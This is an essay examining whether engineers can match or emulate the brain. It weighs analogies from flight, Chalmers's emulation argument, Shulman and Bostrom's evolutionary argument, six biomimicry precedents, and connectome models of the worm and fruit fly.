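Norton thinks no general rules separate good analogies from bad ones, and Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal formula exists. For Norton, a sound analogy rests on a fact that covers both cases, which scientists have to establish by investigation. Galileo could infer mountains on the Moon from moving spots of light because sunlight casts shadows there as it does on Earth. The corresponding fact about brains would be that any material with the right pattern of signals has the same abilities as a brain. If scientists established that fact, the comparison with birds would be unnecessary.

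### Where the precedents might not carry over

People remember successes better than failures. Suppose engineers have tried to match twenty products of nature and have succeeded at eight. Somebody who remembers only the successes will think the record is eight out of eight, when it is eight out of twenty. Kokotajlo says he would like a thorough study of attempts to build things with an obvious biological counterpart, to find out whether flight was typical. Until somebody does one, the induction rests on a sample chosen partly because it supports the conclusion.

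A good partial reply is that failed attempts can later succeed, while successes are rarely lost, since people seldom forget how to build a useful machine. Flight counted as a failure for centuries. The record at any given time therefore understates how many attempts will eventually succeed. This supports the claim that engineers will match the brain at some point, but gives little reason to think they will do it soon. Failures missing from the record also do less damage to the analogy and the existence proof, which don't depend on a success rate.

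A second difficulty is that the precedents matched a function, whereas emulation has to reproduce a mechanism. This isn't an objection for anybody who only wants the brain's abilities. The closest precedents for emulating a brain may be emulators of old computers. But engineers designed those computers, so whoever writes an emulator can look up what the processor does and which physical details are irrelevant. Nobody has a manual for the brain. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, scientists would have to find out which of the brain's physical details are irrelevant, among other things, before they could emulate it.

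Flight also has a plain test, because an aeroplane either stays up or comes down. Researchers can build similar tests, such as Carlsmith's mathematics competition, for single abilities, but no one test covers everything a brain does. Testing an emulation is harder still, since good results in familiar conditions don't guarantee good results in new ones. This difference mostly affects how fast engineers can improve their designs and how confident they can be in the result, but it doesn't show that a good design is out of reach.

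Aeroplane builders also had a principle to work with, while nobody has a general theory of how networks of neurons produce thought. Kokotajlo replies that their understanding was patchier than people now remember. Even in the Wright brothers' day, he says, very basic things about birds remained a mystery, including how a buzzard can glide for miles without moving its wings. Copying a brain might not require a theory, though. According to *A Brief History of Wires in the Brain* (Cobb, 2021), the psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued in 1974 that a complete specification of someone's brain would let scientists simulate its workings without understanding them. Sutherland meant this as a complaint, but it supports the case for emulation.

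Emulating a brain without a theory of how it works requires copying more detail, just as somebody who doesn't know why wings work has to copy the feathers in case they matter. Matthew Cobb expects that applying a theory of neural networks to the human brain will be "the work of centuries". If he is right, emulators will have to either measure a great deal that later turns out to be irrelevant or find out by trial and error what they can leave out.

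The last difference is that building an aeroplane requires no knowledge of any particular bird, while copying a particular person's brain would require an enormous number of facts that no general principle supplies. *Making Sense of the Brain* (2020), a review of Cobb's book in American Scientist, gives an example. The reviewer learned at the age of seven that 7 × 9 = 63 and could still recall it 63 years later. Something in his brain must have changed permanently, but nobody knows which synapses hold the memory or whether it has a single location. A theory of memory could explain how brains store multiplication tables in general, but it couldn't reveal what this man had learned.

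The reply is that this problem affects only copies of a particular person. A generic emulation could learn multiplication tables as people do, provided its makers got the rules of learning right.

### The opposing induction

Precedent can also count against circuits. People have compared the brain with one machine after another, and each comparison has failed, so perhaps the comparison with computers will fail too.

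In Cobb's history of these comparisons, René Descartes suggested in the 1630s that the brain moves the body hydraulically, like the moving statues he had seen in Parisian parks, but experimenters who cut through nerves found no hydraulic fluid. Inventors built the first telegraph systems in the late 1830s, and by 1850 Alfred Smee was writing that whatever an animal sees or hears "is telegraphed to the brain". The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal found the telegraph useful for describing a single neuron, but in 1894 he objected to using it for the whole brain because telegraph networks are fixed, whereas exercise can change and improve a brain. Telephone exchanges seemed a better comparison because operators could connect any caller to any other, but a switchboard doesn't contain even a simple feedback loop, in which a signal returns to influence its own source. Since the 1950s the leading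 comparison has been with computers.

Some brain researchers drew the pessimistic conclusion early. *The Mind Is the Opposite of a Computer* (Mind Matters, 2020) quotes the psychologist Karl Lashley, by way of Cobb. Lashley went through the hydraulic, telephone and computer theories and recommended studying brains and behaviour directly instead of "indulging in far-fetched physical analogies". According to American Scientist, Cobb thinks the comparison with computers is only a metaphor, like its predecessors, and may no longer be useful.

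This induction has the same weaknesses as the one it opposes, since it rests on three or four selected cases. Some comparisons between other organs and machines have lasted. By Descartes's time people understood that the heart is a pump, and that view has held. The American Scientist reviewer thinks the brain is a computer in just the way the heart is a pump, but Cobb and others deny this.

"Failed" is also too strong a word. In 1863 the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz pointed out that the same kind of telegraph wire can ring a bell or explode a mine, depending on the apparatus at its end. He argued that nerves likewise all carry the same kind of signal, and that sensations differ because the brain interprets the signals differently. The brain turned out not to be a telegraph office, but Helmholtz's idea was a real advance. An essay on the history of these comparisons, published by the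 German testing company TÜV SÜD, similarly concludes that the brain isn't a computer but resembles one more than it resembles a clock.

The larger problem is that the conclusion is about whether the brain is like a computer, and a computer doesn't have to be like the brain to match it. Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, gives the solar system as an example of something that follows laws without running an algorithm, and astronomers still simulate it. Unlike a telegraph network, a general-purpose computer can run models of other systems, including telegraph networks, hydraulic statues and solar systems. So a computer could run an accurate model of the brain even if the brain were quite unlike a computer.

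Still, each comparison of the brain to a machine led people to overlook something the machine lacked. The telegraph could not change with practice, and the switchboard had no feedback. Anyone who leaves a feature of the brain out of an emulation because computers have no equivalent could easily make the same mistake.

### Chalmers's emulation argument

Chalmers's emulation argument for human-level artificial intelligence doesn't depend on aeroplanes or on any likeness between brains and computers. The full argument is as follows:

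1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level.
4. Therefore, unless something prevents people from using their abilities, there will be such intelligence before long.

The exception in the conclusion covers disasters, such as a nuclear war, and a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers supports the first premise by pointing out that every other organ seems to be a system of law-governed parts, and he sees no reason to think the brain is different. The third premise holds almost by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour and counts something as an emulation only if it approximately reproduces the brain's behaviour. But a system could match the brain in ability without emulating it, so a proof that nobody could emulate a brain would refute this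 argument without showing that circuits can't match the brain in ability.

Someone might deny the first premise by holding that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some views on which consciousness is not physical, but he finds little evidence for a mind that affects neurons in ways nobody could reproduce, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. Penrose believes the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers might use them too.

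The second premise is the weak one. Chalmers gives two reasons for it. The first is that computers can simulate microscopic physics as closely as anyone likes. This supports only the claim that emulating a brain is possible in principle, not that it will happen "before long", even if that means within centuries, because no foreseeable computer could follow every particle in a brain. To support "before long", Chalmers needs his second reason, the steady progress in simulating biological machines. He says there don't seem to be limits to this progress, which is itself an induction from past success.

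### Evolution as the precedent

Chalmers and Moravec also argue from evolution. Variation and selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. This precedent is the origin of the brain itself, so the argument doesn't depend on whether brains resemble wings. Shulman and Bostrom write out the steps.

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
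2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, then producing machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

The second step isn't obvious, because evolution might need so much luck to produce intelligence that it almost never does. People would still find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, because otherwise they wouldn't exist. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

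Suppose a million planets have life, and intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard for evolution to produce. If it is easy, it appears on 500,000 of the planets, and if it is hard, on five. A visitor from outside picks one of the planets at random and finds intelligent life there. The chance of that was 50 per cent if intelligence is easy and 0.0005 per cent if it is hard, so the visitor should now favour "easy" by 100,000 to 1.

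Unlike the visitor, humans didn't pick the Earth at random. Every civilisation is certain to find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, whether intelligence is easy and there are 500,000 civilisations or it is hard and there are five. So it seems the odds should stay even.

Other evidence doesn't have this problem. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, the use of echoes to find objects, as bats do. Suppose it seems equally likely that echolocation evolves on every planet with intelligent observers or on only 1 per cent of them. People could have existed without bats, so they might have found no echolocation. Finding it makes the first possibility 100 times as likely as the second.

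This reasoning relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption, that observers should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers there are. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, that our own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the example, there are 100,000 times as many civilisations if intelligence is easy. If they all have the same population, the odds return to 100,000 to 1, as they were for the visitor, and the second step of the argument holds.

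Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which intelligence, if it is hard to evolve, arises on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life. Somebody who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption should still bet heavily that intelligence is easy to evolve, even if the biological evidence favoured "hard" by a trillion trillion to one. A principle that lets someone override so much evidence by reasoning alone is hard to trust, and philosophers disagree about whether to accept it.

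Without it, the case depends on what evolution did in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools, and crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. Humans could have existed without any of this, so it is evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly capable brain without extraordinary luck. But it isn't evidence about the origin of nervous systems, because all these animals inherited theirs from the same ancestor. Nor does it show that evolution can readily get from a crow's intelligence to a person's, since no other species has done so. Humans may have prevented that by driving their closest relatives to extinction and taking over the niche.

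The timing of evolution gives a further clue. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>. Among the rare planets that succeed, the share that finish in the first 80 per cent of the available time is therefore about 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>. Humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through the Earth's habitable period, if it has 1.1 billion years left. With seven hard steps, 21 per cent of successful planets would produce intelligence as early as the Earth did, a figure Shulman and Bostrom report from the economist Robin Hanson. With twenty steps the share would be about 1 per cent, and with a hundred it would be practically zero.

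Evolution probably didn't need dozens of extremely unlikely steps, or "hard steps", and Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. But the model limits only the number of hard steps. A single step could have been arbitrarily unlikely, and the evolutionary timeline would look much the same. Overall, they judge that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't defeat it.

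That leaves the third step, from what evolution can do to what engineers can do. One way to defend it is to propose that engineers rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons between them. Simulating each of these with a simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second, and squeezing a billion years of evolution into one year multiplies the speed required by a billion:

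10<sup>25</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP/s.

Their full range, for models with less or more detail, runs from 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>. Colossus 2, with a peak of about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, is nearly seven billion times too slow for even the lowest figure. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, since most natural selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say that this might cut the requirement by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and that they have no good way to tell which.

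The alternative is to trust that humans are ingenious enough to find a shorter route. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this could be true but insist that support for it must come from outside the argument from evolution. One possible source is the record of engineers' attempts at other problems that evolution had already solved.

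## What happened when engineers set out to do what nature does

Flight is the example people cite most often, and its history is unusually well documented. The pioneers explained what they took from birds, and sceptics published their reasons for expecting the pioneers to fail.

### What the pioneers took from birds

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who made about 2,000 glides in the 1890s, thought people would fly only if they copied birds closely. "We must take the bird for our model," he wrote in *Bird flight as a basis of aviation* (Lilienthal, 1911), the English translation of a book from 1889. He recommended the gull, whose inner wing hardly moves and holds the bird up while the tip beats and pulls it forward. He thought a flying machine's wing should curve like a bird's, with a depth of about one-twelfth of its width, and that the pilot should beat the tips with his legs. He did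 not think a light, powerful motor was essential.

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, kept the curved wing but dropped the flapping tips. Their 1900 glider had a flatter curve, 1 in 22, and lifted much less than they had calculated. In 1901 they changed to Lilienthal's curve of 1 in 12, as Wilbur told a society of engineers in *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901). Their wind-tunnel tests that winter led them back to a flatter wing.

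The most important thing the Wrights learned from birds was a method of balancing. Lilienthal had steadied his gliders by swinging his body, and he died after a crash in 1896. In a letter of May 1900, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur described watching buzzards that a gust had tipped sideways. They seemed to level themselves by twisting one wing tip up and the other down, so he planned a machine whose wings would twist the same way. His *Observations on Soaring* (Wright, 1900) also reports that buzzards, which hold their wings in a shallow V, had more trouble in strong winds than hawks and eagles, which hold theirs level.

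It is hard to say how much watching birds helped. Orville Wright reportedly compared learning flight from a bird to learning magic from a magician, because you notice the important things only once you know the trick.

The Wrights' airplane had no feathers and was driven by propellers instead of flapping wings. It had a small control surface in front of the wings, where a bird has its head. The Wrights braced the two wings like a truss bridge, as the civil engineer Octave Chanute had done in his gliders. Later builders soon replaced the twisting wing, the most direct borrowing from the buzzard, with hinged flaps.

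### What the sceptics said

Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous astronomers in America, published *Is the Airship Coming?* (Newcomb) in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901. His main argument was about size. If one flying machine is twice as long, wide and high as another of the same design, it has eight times the volume and therefore eight times the weight, but only four times the wing surface. Small machines therefore have an advantage, as small animals do. Insects fly easily, while the condor is said to struggle after a heavy meal. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be "the handiwork of a watchmaker" and would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that inventors would need a new metal or a new force to carry a man.

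The geometry is correct, but it leaves out speed. The lift on a wing is

*L* = ½ *ρ* *V*<sup>2</sup> *S* *C*

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *V* the speed, *S* the wing area and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. If the weight rises eightfold and the area fourfold, *V*<sup>2</sup> has to double, so the larger machine must fly about 41 per cent faster. Drag is roughly the same fraction of the weight in both machines, and power is drag times speed, so each kilogram also needs about 41 per cent more power. Newcomb had found a real penalty for size, but better engines could pay it.

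He returned to the subject in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights' first powered flight. He pointed out that an aeroplane stays up only because it is moving, and asked how it could ever stop. "Once he stops he falls a dead mass," he wrote of the pilot (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024). This is also a real problem, and pilots solve it by touching down while still moving fast, which is why most aeroplanes need wheels and a runway.

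In the same article, according to Today in Science History, Newcomb thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would find natural forces to carry people between continents faster than any bird. But he denied that people could fly far with "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force", words that Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* later quoted against him. The Wrights used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine, all familiar in 1901.

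Newcomb's 1901 article also attacked the argument from precedent. People kept telling him, "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible." He answered that the wonders people get are seldom the ones they have long sought. Someone in 1800 imagining the next century would have predicted flying machines and missed the railway, the telegraph and the telephone. Mathematicians had tried for thousands of years to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, and eventually proved it impossible with the permitted methods. Newcomb was wrong about flight, but his argument is still a fair warning about any goal that people have pursued for centuries without success.

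### Engine power and bird muscle

Kokotajlo thinks the power-to-weight ratio of engines largely explains when powered flight arrived. He and an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for engines of the period and plotted them by date. The ratio rose over the decades and reached that of bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who would fly first, but that the decade in which it happened depended on engines.

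Other sources give a similar picture. Introducing Wright's lecture in 1901, Chanute said that the lightest steam engine had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower fifteen years earlier, and that some now weighed only 10. The Wrights' 1903 engine produced 12 horsepower and weighed 180 pounds, according to *1903 Engine*. *Small deviations in kinematics and body form dictate muscle performances* (Deetjen, Chin and colleagues, 2024) uses measurements of doves just after take-off to estimate the average output of their main flight muscle. The estimates range from 206 to 256 watts per kilogram, depending on how much energy the bird stores in a tendon to help raise the wing. *Hovering hummingbird wing aerodynamics during the annual cycle* gives a momentary peak of 379 watts per kilogram for hummingbirds.

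| Source of power | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Railway locomotive, about 1886 | 8 |
| Lightest steam engine, about 1886 | 27 |
| Lightest steam engines, 1901 | 164 |
| Light gas engines, 1901 | 110 to 130 |
| Wright engine, 1903 | 110 |
| Dove flight muscle, average at take-off | 206 to 256 |
| Hummingbird flight muscle, peak while hovering | 379 |

By these figures, the Wright engine had only about half the power of a dove's muscle for its weight. But taking off is one of the most strenuous things a dove does, and steam engines were improving so fast that a factor of two represents about six years of progress. The comparison can therefore identify the decade of powered flight, but not the year.

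The data set has other limits, most of which Kokotajlo states. Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many engines. For many steam engines, the weight given is for the whole locomotive, which makes the engines look worse than they were. The figure for birds comes from one species.

Old claims about engine power also need checking. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* describes a steam engine by the English inventor John Stringfellow that weighed 13 pounds with its boiler and supposedly produced just over one horsepower. That is 138 watts per kilogram, more than the Wrights had decades later. The magazine had calculated the power from the size and speed of the piston instead of measuring it. The American scientist Samuel Langley examined the engine and concluded that it could never have produced more than a tenth of that power, according to *Samuel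 Pierpoint Langley*. If the original claim had been right, engines would have nearly matched bird muscle in power per kilogram a generation before anybody flew, and Kokotajlo's pattern would look much weaker.

A more general objection is that anyone who knows when flight arrived can search for a quantity that reached nature's level at the right time. Kokotajlo says he guessed the quantity before he had any data, but he already knew when flight had arrived. Better evidence comes from people who made the guess before then. In 1853 a reader's letter in Scientific American's *Flying* suggested measuring the power-to-weight ratio of birds and testing every proposed flying machine against it. The reader wrote that a machine below the ratio "must inevitably fail". The editor added that a machine's fuel also has to be light enough to carry. In the early 1890s the inventor Hiram Maxim likewise assumed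 that a motor would have to match a bird's power-to-weight ratio, according to *The Dominion of the Air*.

So some people named the right quantity in advance, but others named something else. Lilienthal thought powerful motors were optional, and in 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that flight chiefly needed "skill rather than machinery". The following year he told the engineers that wings and engines were already good enough, and that only the problems of balancing and steering remained. His example was an 8,000-pound steam machine, evidently Maxim's, that had lifted itself off the ground in the early 1890s but could not be controlled. The Wrights' own engine supports his view, since they designed it to give 8 horsepower, built it with one mechanic in about two months, and got 12.

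Engines good enough for flight therefore seem to have existed for about ten years before the first powered flight. This fits Kokotajlo's claim about decades, but it shows that power was not sufficient. Someone still had to work out how to control an aircraft, and the Wrights did that with gliders, which have no engine.

Aeroplanes are still worse than birds in several ways. Kokotajlo lists energy efficiency, soaring, and taking off from rough ground. Airliners also can't land on a branch, heal a damaged wing, or reproduce. Engineers achieved what people wanted most from flight, which was carrying heavy loads a long way at high speed.

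### Six other attempts

One success proves little about engineers in general, so this section covers six cases. In each, nature performs a function that engineers have also tried to perform.

The camera's inventors borrowed less from the eye than it might seem. People had projected images into dark rooms through a small hole for centuries before Johannes Kepler used the same optics, in 1604, to explain how the eye works. Nicéphore Niépce made the first lasting photographs in the 1820s, and electronic sensors followed around 1970. Cameras now record distant detail, very fast motion and infrared light that no human eye can see. The eye and the camera both use a lens to form an image on a light-sensitive surface, but neither film nor silicon detects light with the retina's chemistry.

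The retina also processes what it receives, condensing signals from more than 100 million receptor cells into about a million nerve fibres. Replacing part of a retina is much harder than taking a photograph. In 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported a trial of a chip with 378 light-sensitive pixels, which surgeons place under the retina of people with advanced macular degeneration. After a year, 26 of the 32 people tested could read noticeably more of an eye chart, but the vision the chip provides is far cruder than normal sight.

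**The artificial heart** has an easily stated function, pumping blood. In 1953 the surgeon John Gibbon used a machine to do the work of a patient's heart and lungs during an operation. Lasting replacements have proved much harder to build. In 1982 surgeons in Utah gave Barney Clark a Jarvik-7, an artificial heart with two beating chambers and valves, and he lived for 112 days.

A newer design, the BiVACOR, replaces the beating chambers with a single spinning disc that magnets hold in place, much as the aeroplane replaced flapping with a propeller. Surgeons first implanted one in 2024, and an Australian man lived with his for more than 100 days before he received a donor heart in 2025. A natural heart can run for eighty years without outside power, whereas artificial hearts need external batteries, carry a risk of clots and infection, and mostly keep people alive until a transplant.

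**Nitrogen fixation** turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, which plants need to make proteins. Certain bacteria do this with an enzyme called nitrogenase. Fritz Haber demonstrated an industrial route in 1909, and the German company BASF opened the first large plant in 1913. The reaction is

N<sub>2</sub> + 3H<sub>2</sub> → 2NH<sub>3</sub>

and it runs over an iron catalyst at 400 to 500 °C and more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure. Fertiliser from this process now helps grow the food of nearly half the world's people. Haber had no enzyme to copy, since chemists worked out the structure of nitrogenase only in 1992.

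The bacteria fix nitrogen at ordinary temperature and pressure, in soil or inside the roots of a bean plant, which no factory can do. But the process takes a lot of energy. The enzyme uses at least 16 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, for every molecule of nitrogen.

Whether **artificial photosynthesis** has matched the natural kind depends on how one describes the function. In 1912 the chemist Giacomo Ciamician called for industry to run on sunlight as plants do, and in 1972 Akira Fujishima and Kenichi Honda reported splitting water with light and a titanium dioxide electrode. If the function is to capture solar energy, engineers have surpassed plants. Crops typically store about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, while ordinary solar panels turn more than 20 per cent into electricity. In 2016 a Stanford team used a solar cell and two electrolysers to store 30 per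 cent of the energy in concentrated sunlight as hydrogen over a 48-hour run.

Engineers are nowhere near building a device that, like a plant, makes sugar from water and ordinary air, grows from a seed and replaces its own worn-out parts. Devices that carry out the whole process in one piece, as a leaf does, tend to be inefficient or to wear out quickly. A 100-square-metre panel array in Japan, which split water with a light-absorbing powder, reached a peak efficiency of only 0.76 per cent in results from 2021.

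With **spider silk**, by contrast, the engineers who came closest to matching nature copied the material itself. Kevlar, which the DuPont chemist Stephanie Kwolek discovered in 1965, is about three times as strong as the silk that spiders hang from. But silk stretches much further before it snaps, so it absorbs about three times as much energy. To get both strength and stretch, biologists put spider genes into bacteria, goats and other organisms. For years the resulting fibres were weak, partly because the proteins were shorter than a spider's. In 2018 researchers at Washington University in St. Louis made a full-size protein in bacteria and spun it into fibres about as strong and tough as natural silk.

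In 2023 Junpeng Mi and colleagues in China reported even tougher fibres, but they relied on silkworms with a spider gene to spin them. Nobody yet produces fibre of this quality as cheaply as nylon or on the same scale.

**The minimal cell** is the closest of the six to emulation. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other organism known to grow on its own in the laboratory. They assembled its genome chemically but had to put it into an existing cell for it to work. They copied 149 of the genes without knowing what they did, because the cell died or grew badly when those genes were missing.

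Other researchers have simulated such cells on computers. In 2012 Jonathan Karr and colleagues at Stanford modelled a bacterium with 525 genes by joining 28 smaller models, each with its own mathematics. A group led by Zaida Luthey-Schulten at the University of Illinois then modelled a cell with 493 genes, a close relative of the Venter cell. Their 2022 simulation covered 20 minutes of the cell's life in three dimensions. By 2025 they had simulated the whole cycle of about 100 minutes, in which the cell grows, copies its chromosome and divides. The model reproduces measured quantities such as the time the cell takes to double, and the simulated cells vary slightly from run to run, as real cells vary.

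This model fits Sandberg and Bostrom's description of an emulation fairly well, at a level of detail between whole molecules and chemical concentrations. But the group used microscope images to constrain how the cell changes shape, and the model can't show what the genes of unknown function do. A human cell is also far larger and has about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

### Matched functions and copied mechanisms

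| Case | Key dates | Function matched? | Mechanism copied? | What still falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 1903 | Yes, and exceeded in speed and load | Partly: curved wings and, at first, twisting | Efficiency, rough landings, self-repair |
| Camera | 1820s | Yes, for recording images | No, apart from the shared optics | The retina's processing; replacing lost sight |
| Artificial heart | 1953, 1982, 2024 | For hours outside the body, for months inside it | At first; newer designs drop the beat | Lasting a lifetime without outside power |
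| Nitrogen fixation | 1909, 1913 | Yes, on a vast scale | No | Working at ordinary temperature and pressure |
| Artificial photosynthesis | 1912, 1972 | Yes for capturing energy, no for making sugar from air | Mostly not | Durability, cost, complex products |
| Spider silk | 1965, 2018 | In the laboratory | Yes, the protein | Cheap production |
| Minimal or simulated cell | 2012, 2016, 2025 | For one very simple kind of cell | Yes, almost entirely | Genes nobody understands; larger cells |

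The clearest successes are flight, the camera and nitrogen fixation. In each case, engineers could state their goal in a few words and measure whether they had reached it. They could also use means that no animal could, such as petrol, or gas at 450 °C. They copied little from nature, and often understood its method only afterwards. Living things work at mild temperatures, repair themselves and grow from common materials, and engineers have usually given up these features.

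Spider silk is an exception to the pattern. Chemists who didn't copy silk made a stronger fibre, but the people who wanted silk's full combination of properties had to copy its protein. The heart is a different kind of exception. Its function is as simple as any in the table and engineers dropped nature's mechanism, yet after seventy years they still can't build a replacement that lasts a lifetime. Pumping turned out to be easier than making a machine that can work in contact with blood and tissue for decades, which a machine that only has to think would not need to do.

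These cases moderately support the expectation that machines will match particular abilities of the brain by their own methods, especially testable ones. They give less support to the claim that one machine will match all of the brain's abilities, because most of the successes came from isolating one function and leaving out the rest. Only the silk and cell cases are very relevant to emulation. Both show that people can copy a mechanism before they fully understand it, but silk is a single material and the cell is among the simplest that can live.

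A different choice of cases would give a different score. The rule excludes things that nature doesn't do, but hundreds of candidates remain. Almost every case would be a success if the list consisted of vehicles and sensors, such as submarines, sonar and microphones. A list of organs, with the kidney, liver and pancreas alongside the heart, would show partial substitutes that keep people alive but fall well short of the originals.

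Nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun, would be hard to score. Engineers achieved it in a bomb in 1952, and in 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. Newcomb's own example was rainmaking. Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and bring down rain by bombarding the sky with explosives, which he thought as futile as using dynamite to raise the tide in New York Harbor. Modern cloud seeding can add some rain or snow when suitable clouds are present, but nobody can make it rain from a clear sky.

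## Attempts to copy whole nervous systems

The most relevant precedent for copying a human brain would be a copy of a smaller one. Nobody has yet emulated the whole nervous system of any animal, but researchers have mapped several and turned some of the maps into working models. An emulation needs a wiring map, recordings of neural activity, and a model that fits both. Progress on these varies widely between animals.

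### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so its nervous system ought to be the easiest to copy. John White and colleagues spent about fifteen years mapping its wiring and published the result in 1986. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't handle the task, so they traced the neurons in coloured pen on printed microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the map combined five worms, including a larva and a male. Biologists have since mapped about ten individual worms and found that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

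A home computer can easily run a model of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, so if a wiring map were enough for an emulation, somebody would have emulated the worm decades ago.

The map shows which cells touch, but not how strongly one affects another. Few of the worm's neurons seem to fire spikes. Most pass on gradual changes in voltage, and researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a handful of the neurons. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that researchers couldn't have predicted from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that includes them.

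The existing models reproduce a small part of what the animal does. In OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulated neurons make a simulated body crawl. For most of the project's history, though, the body sent nothing back to the neurons. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, adds that feedback. It has 136 detailed multi-compartment neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. But Zhao and colleagues checked only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings. They also adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms, and a different set of synapses might have matched it as well.

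Neither model learns, whereas a real worm learns to prefer smells it has encountered with food and to avoid temperatures it associates with harm.

Another approach ignores the wiring and tries to predict neural activity directly. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best network could predict about the next 20 seconds. To predict about two minutes, they would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

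In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, the doctor who led the project behind Zanichelli and colleagues' report, argues that the worm is unusually hard to record. He is replying to people who doubt that anyone will emulate a brain, who often bring up the worm. As it crawls, its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm that is held still and less than a third in one that moves freely. Biologists also couldn't activate its neurons with light until 2005.

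This is a fair explanation of why forty years have produced so little, and it means the serious attempt is nearer twenty years old than forty. But a wiring map by itself still doesn't give you a working animal, as the worm shows about as clearly as one case can.

### The fruit fly

In 2024 a large collaboration called FlyWire published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its errors.

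Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a model the same year. They used about 127,400 of the neurons and modelled each as a leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron. Each connection's strength was its number of synapses multiplied by a constant that was the same for the whole brain, and the predicted neurotransmitter determined whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. They fitted only this constant, choosing it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a motor neuron for the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, to about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate.

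Then they tested it. They activated other taste neurons in the model, along with the neurons that detect movement of the antennae, and compared the results with recordings from real flies. They silenced simulated neurons and checked whether silencing the same ones changed the behaviour of living flies. They also used light to switch on neurons that the model had picked out as sufficient for feeding or grooming. The model was right in 91 per cent of 164 predictions. (An article about a later project, Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, puts the accuracy at 95 per cent, but Shiu is one of the people who wrote the 2025 report that gives 91.)

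The 91 per cent score would be less impressive if most of the predictions were that a neuron would have no effect on feeding, because predicting "no effect" every time would then also score well. Still, the model produced a new prediction, that a little-understood type of taste neuron inhibits feeding, and another study used the model to identify circuits that make a walking fly stop.

This is the best evidence so far that copying can work. A model with one adjustable number can't get many right answers through tuning, so the wiring must contain a lot of information about what the circuits do. The worm's wiring has been much less informative, perhaps because the worm relies more on chemicals that bypass its synapses.

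However, the model omits much of what a fly's brain does. Its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. It has no gap junctions. It represents dopamine as a simple excitatory signal, although in real flies dopamine also changes the strength of synapses when the animal learns. The model's synapses never change, so it can't learn. Real flies remember being rejected by a mate, recall how past fights turned out, and copy each other's choices of food.

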